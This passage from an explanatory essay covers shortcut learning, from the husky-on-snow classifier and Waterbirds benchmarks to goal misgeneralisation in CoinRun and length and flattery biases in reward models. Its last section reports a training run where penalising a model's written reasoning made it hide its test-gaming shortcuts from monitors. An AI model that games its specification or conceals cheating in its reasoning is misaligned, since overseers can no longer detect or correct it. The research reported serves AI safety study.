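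One unplanned case also involves huskies. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, examined how a network trained on ImageNet separates Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes, a similar breed. Grass and the tops of human heads counted towards "malamute". To check this, they pasted a person into the corner of 60 pictures that the network had classified as huskies. The average husky score fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and the average malamute score rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch in the same place lowered the husky score only to 0.342 and did not raise the malamute score, so covering part of the picture accounts for about a third of the fall. The person came from a picture that the network had classified as a malamute, and other people might have had less effect.

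### How common are they?

Branwen thinks serious cases are uncommon. If they were common, people could point to many deployed systems that such a fault had made useless, instead of repeating a story from the 1960s. Developers also now vary the brightness and framing of their training pictures and usually start from networks trained on huge, varied collections, so a crude trick such as measuring brightness is less likely to succeed. Branwen also cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which a car classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57% to 36% when tested on cars from PASCAL. The drop was large, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars.

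This is a reasonable answer to the tank story, but "useless" is a demanding standard. A model can rely on a shortcut, lose 20 points in new conditions and still stay in use. We also know only about the cases that somebody found, and the horse tag went unnoticed in a collection that many experts used. The true number must be higher than the published one, but these examples don't show by how much.

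*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those that data collection introduces, such as the horse tag. More careful sampling should remove the correlation between the tag and horses, but not the one between waterbirds and water, because even a perfectly representative collection of waterbird photographs would show many of the birds on water.

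### From stories to measurements

Geirhos and colleagues gave the problem a testable definition by sorting decision rules according to which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data, while the intended rule works on all three.

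"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network classified similar new pictures easily, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons swapped corners, because it had learned to tell them apart by position. It could also have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The shortcut a model learns therefore depends on its design as well as its data.

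Waterbirds, a benchmark from 2019, applies the same idea to photographs. Lim and colleagues give its make-up: in training, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land, while in the test set the split is 50:50 for both. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on it. They divide the pictures into groups by label and background, calculate the accuracy in each group, and take the lowest:

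worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (correct answers in *g* ÷ pictures in *g*)

Here is an invented classifier, tested on 2,000 held-out pictures with the same mix as the training data.

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 20 | 40% |
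| All | 2,000 | 1,912 | 95.6% |

The ordinary score is 95.6% and the worst-group score is 40%. With 500 pictures in each group and the same rates, the ordinary score would drop to 74%, but the worst-group score would stay at 40%. The standard error for each weak group would also fall, from about 7 points with 50 pictures to about 2 with 500. The 2016 husky experiment, with ten photographs, is an extreme case. Overall accuracy was 80%, but worst-group accuracy was zero because each of the two mistakes was the only picture in its group.

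By 2023 Waterbirds had become fairly easy. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, note that GroupDRO, a method that trains a model to do well on its weakest group, had reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on it. They built a harder dataset of 152,064 computer-generated pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis on six backgrounds, including snow. In the simplest version, nearly all the training corgis are on snow and nearly all the training dachshunds are in a jungle. The two breeds swap backgrounds in the test pictures.

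In the hardest version, every bulldog and dachshund in the training pictures has a beach or snow behind it, and every labrador and corgi has a mountain or desert. The two pairs of breeds then swap backgrounds for the test. A classifier that used only the background would get every test picture wrong, and one that guessed would get 25% right. A small network with ordinary training got 47.0%, and the best of five special training methods raised this to 58.3%, so these networks used the dogs to some extent but the backgrounds still misled them. Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations partly by how badly an ordinary classifier did on them, so the scores show how badly classifiers can do rather than how they typically do.

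### Recent models

Vision-language models learn from pictures together with text, often from far larger collections than the older classifiers used. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that the image-reading parts of two widely used ones, CLIP and SigLIP 2, are still vulnerable to misleading backgrounds. These models represent a scene roughly as the sum of an object part and a background part, and Zaazou and Thomas use synthetic pictures to separate the two. They believe they are the first to pass 90% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the expected background. The background cue in the husky photographs also had no exceptions, and synthetic pictures supply information that such a training set lacks.

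Larger models alone do not seem to solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) argues this in its title and compares overall accuracy with worst-group accuracy on two benchmarks. In one, UrbanCars, both the background and a second object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can point to the wrong type of car. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) links this reliance on context to hallucination, in which a model reports an absent object because the setting usually contains one.

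The size of the background's effect is hard to measure. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into easy and hard sets by how well CLIP does on them. A model may score lower on the hard set because it confuses similar species, rather than because of the background. The paper instead tests 18 versions of CLIP on pictures that vary in controlled ways.

The most detailed figures come from Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers agreed on 194 of them. The researchers then generated pictures with and without the cue for each of the 194, and kept the 124 questions on which the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by at least 30 points.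 A typical question is about the weather in a picture of someone holding an umbrella in sunshine.

They then tested 15 models. Guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original 124 questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
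| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The first column exaggerates the problem, especially for GPT-4o, because the questions come from that model's mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, though their questions were also chosen for difficulty. On these pictures, the 15 models scored 30 to 50 points lower than on ordinary questions.

The sifting also gives a rough idea of how often such errors occur. The 194 errors that reviewers blamed on a misleading cue are 1.7% of GPT-4o's mistakes and 0.35% of all the questions. These figures are probably too low, because the reviewers saw only the errors that GPT-4o had selected. Eye-catching objects and objects that often occur together make up 70% of the 124 cases, so backgrounds such as a lake or a snowfield make up at most 30%. Much stronger models have since replaced o3 and o4-mini, the newest in the test, so the scores are a poor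 guide to the best models of late 2026.

Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%, about the level of guessing. Yang and colleagues got a larger gain by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures containing some of the cues. Its score on cues it had not seen rose from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by 14%. The researchers take the drop as a sign that part of models' ordinary accuracy comes from such shortcuts, which is plausible, since an umbrella usually does mean rain.

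## What can the example teach about AI systems that pursue goals?

The husky classifier is a clear example of a system that learned the wrong rule from correct feedback. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have seen agents in simulated worlds do the same. The classifier doesn't pursue anything, so on its own it is weak evidence about agents. The example is more relevant when developers use a flawed classifier to score another system's work, because training then pushes the second system towards whatever the classifier wrongly rewards. The reward models used to train chatbots do this kind of scoring, and they have flaws of this kind.

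### Huskies and tanks in alignment writing

Few alignment texts mention the husky example. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) include it in an appendix of examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*, with detecting wolves as the intended goal and detecting snow as the learned goal. Their term, goal misgeneralisation, covers systems that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations even though their training signal was correct. Forum discussions of the term sometimes use the husky example too.

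An older argument uses the tank story. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, retold it in 2008 in a passage that Branwen quotes. He admitted that the story might not be true, but thought it illustrated a fundamental problem for the field: a system trained on examples may learn something other than what its trainers meant. He later used the story to warn against teaching an advanced AI its goals by example. Because the husky experiment took place, it supports the general point better than the tank story does.

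### Correct labels, wrong rule

People sometimes retell the husky case as a story about a machine that did exactly what it was told. That description fits specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the objective as written without doing what its designers intended. Branwen's examples include a program that steered a boat in a racing game. It earned points for hitting targets, so it circled, hitting them repeatedly, and never finished the race.

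*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two failures by how the unwanted behaviour scores on the training objective, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralisation. The boat scored well by circling, whereas a classifier that answers "Wolf" for a husky on snow gets that picture wrong by the standard it was trained on. All 20 training labels were correct, but the photographs didn't single out the intended rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both an imperfect objective and bad generalisation from it.

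It is less clear that the classifier has a "goal" at all. We could call it a competent snow detector or an incompetent wolf detector, since its answers fit both descriptions. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of ability and failures of goal are hard to separate in programs that only label things. An agent takes many steps, so an observer can see which of its abilities still work.

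### The coin at the end of the level

The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and is worth 10 points, the only points available. The agent was a neural network that received only the screen's pixels as input and learned by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

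The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Throughout training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, just as "wolf" and "snow" had fitted the same labels.

The share of coins collected can mislead, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

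Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned instead. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it was heading right rather than towards the wall. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level and highest just before the wall, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. The two networks had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward. Heat maps highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but did not show whether the coin mattered too.

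The paper's formal definition compares two explanations of a path τ that an agent takes. Let p_agt(τ) be the path's probability averaged over agents with various goals, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over fixed rules that have no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, a calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that paths leading reliably to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and the researchers didn't apply it to CoinRun.

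When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. Such exceptions don't always help this much. In a maze game where the cheese was at first always in the top right corner, the researchers gradually widened the area in which it could appear, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large. The linear classifier that Puli and colleagues trained also still relied on its shortcut, although one training example in ten contradicted it.

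### Two objections

Branwen thinks stories about biased data distract from the worse problem of systems that optimise the wrong objective. In Branwen's view, biased data tends to be self-limiting because each mistake a system makes in use is a new counterexample for its next round of training. But more data cannot repair a wrong reward function, and a better algorithm only makes it more harmful. Branwen also thinks badly chosen objectives are much more common than serious bias in data, because people think about where their data comes from but seldom about how much harm different errors would do.

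The CoinRun result partly supports this, since an agent that kept training on the new levels would earn no reward for running past the coin. But a system learns from its mistakes only if somebody notices them and feeds them back into training, and a husky labelled "Wolf" in a photo archive may go unnoticed for years. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes the middle position that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many spurious links between reward and surroundings, but that some might remain even if the rewards were right.

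The other objection concerns the classifier itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an imaginary agent trained in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with a blue door, the agent might go to the door, or it might search just as capably for red objects. On the online forum LessWrong, a reader of an introduction to this subject asked how the maze agent differs from an image classifier that has learned the wrong cue. The author replied that the agent searches for ways to reach something, while the classifier only applies rules. When pressed, the author conceded that there might be no sharp line between the two, and suggested that a system is dangerous only if it has a very large set of possible outputs, some of them harmful.

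By that standard the husky classifier is harmless. It has two possible outputs, and it can't act on the world to produce more snow. But a program that does search could use the classifier's score as its target.

### When the wolf score becomes a target

Suppose a drawing program's reward is the invented wolf score from the three-patch example, 0.14 + 0.70*s* + 0.04*h* + 0.02*b*. Here *s* now stands for how much snow the picture contains, and *h* and *b* for how well the program has drawn a wolf's head and body, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

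| Picture | Wolf score |
|---|---|
| Blank | 0.14 |
| Perfect wolf, no snow | 0.20 |
| Snow, no animal | 0.84 |
| Perfect wolf on snow | 0.90 |

Snow adds 0.70 and a perfect animal adds 0.06, so snow adds nearly twelve times as much. Even with a perfect wolf, the program can't reach 0.5 until *s* is about 0.43.

Whether this does any harm depends on whether the program has to draw less of the wolf to add more snow. If it doesn't, it will draw a perfect wolf on snow, which is still a picture of a wolf. If its effort is limited so that *s* + *h* + *b* can be at most 1, the highest-scoring picture is all snow. A program that began with a half-finished wolf (*h* and *b* both 0.5, score 0.17) would raise its score to 0.84 by replacing the wolf with snow.

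Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximising a proxy lowers the true value. In the model it discusses, features compete for limited resources, and maximising a proxy that leaves some of them out drives those features to their lowest possible level. In one example, the true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither feature below zero. Maximising *x* gives about 4.25 for *x* and 0 for *y*. Someone who started with 3 of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, but someone who started with 2 of each rises from 4 to 4.25. So a flawed score doesn't guarantee a bad result, though the risk grows when there is a lot to lose in the features it leaves out.

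### Snow in reward models

Chatbot developers really do train against learned scores. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one that people preferred. If it gives the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If longer answers usually won in the recorded pairs, length can raise the score, much as snow raised the wolf score.

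Recent work finds many such cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures reward models' bias toward length, paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks, among other features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds overconfidence, agreement with the user and the position of an answer, and reports that such biases persist in the best current reward models. *DynaCF* (2026) warns that training a chatbot against reward model scores can amplify these biases. The mechanism has some experimental support. Neth cites work from 2023 in which training against a simplified reward model eventually worsened true performance.

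The cues are also present in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the preference benchmark RewardBench2 for surface features that correlate with the labels, without testing any reward model. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of one label by 161. Refusing may well be the right answer there, but the apology doesn't make it right. In another part of the benchmark, length and formatting were associated mainly with rejected answers, so a model that had learned to favour long answers elsewhere would do badly on it.

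Agreement with the user is less like the snow. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. If people choose flattering answers over true ones, the labels differ from what the developers want, and a reward model that learns to favour flattery has learned its labels correctly. The objective is then badly specified, unlike in the husky example, where the labels were correct. Length lies somewhere in between, because a longer answer is sometimes better. The same paper cites a 2025 result by Bu and colleagues, in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

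Removing one cue can also make a system rely more on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers correct for length, training may instead push the model toward agreeing with the user or expressing confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that a length correction could backfire. On data unlike that used to fit the correction, the rank correlation between length and reward for one model rose from 0.369 to 0.441. In another test it barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.305.

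These findings weaken Branwen's contrast between biased data and wrong objectives. The reward model is the chatbot's objective, and it can learn a spurious feature from the preference data as a shortcut. A chatbot that then pads its answers to score higher is gaming its specification.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A "shortcut" here is an action, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task, not a spurious feature like snow.

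*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

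In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Mentions of cheating had been a useful proxy for cheating while nobody trained against them. The penalty made them less useful without making the model more honest.
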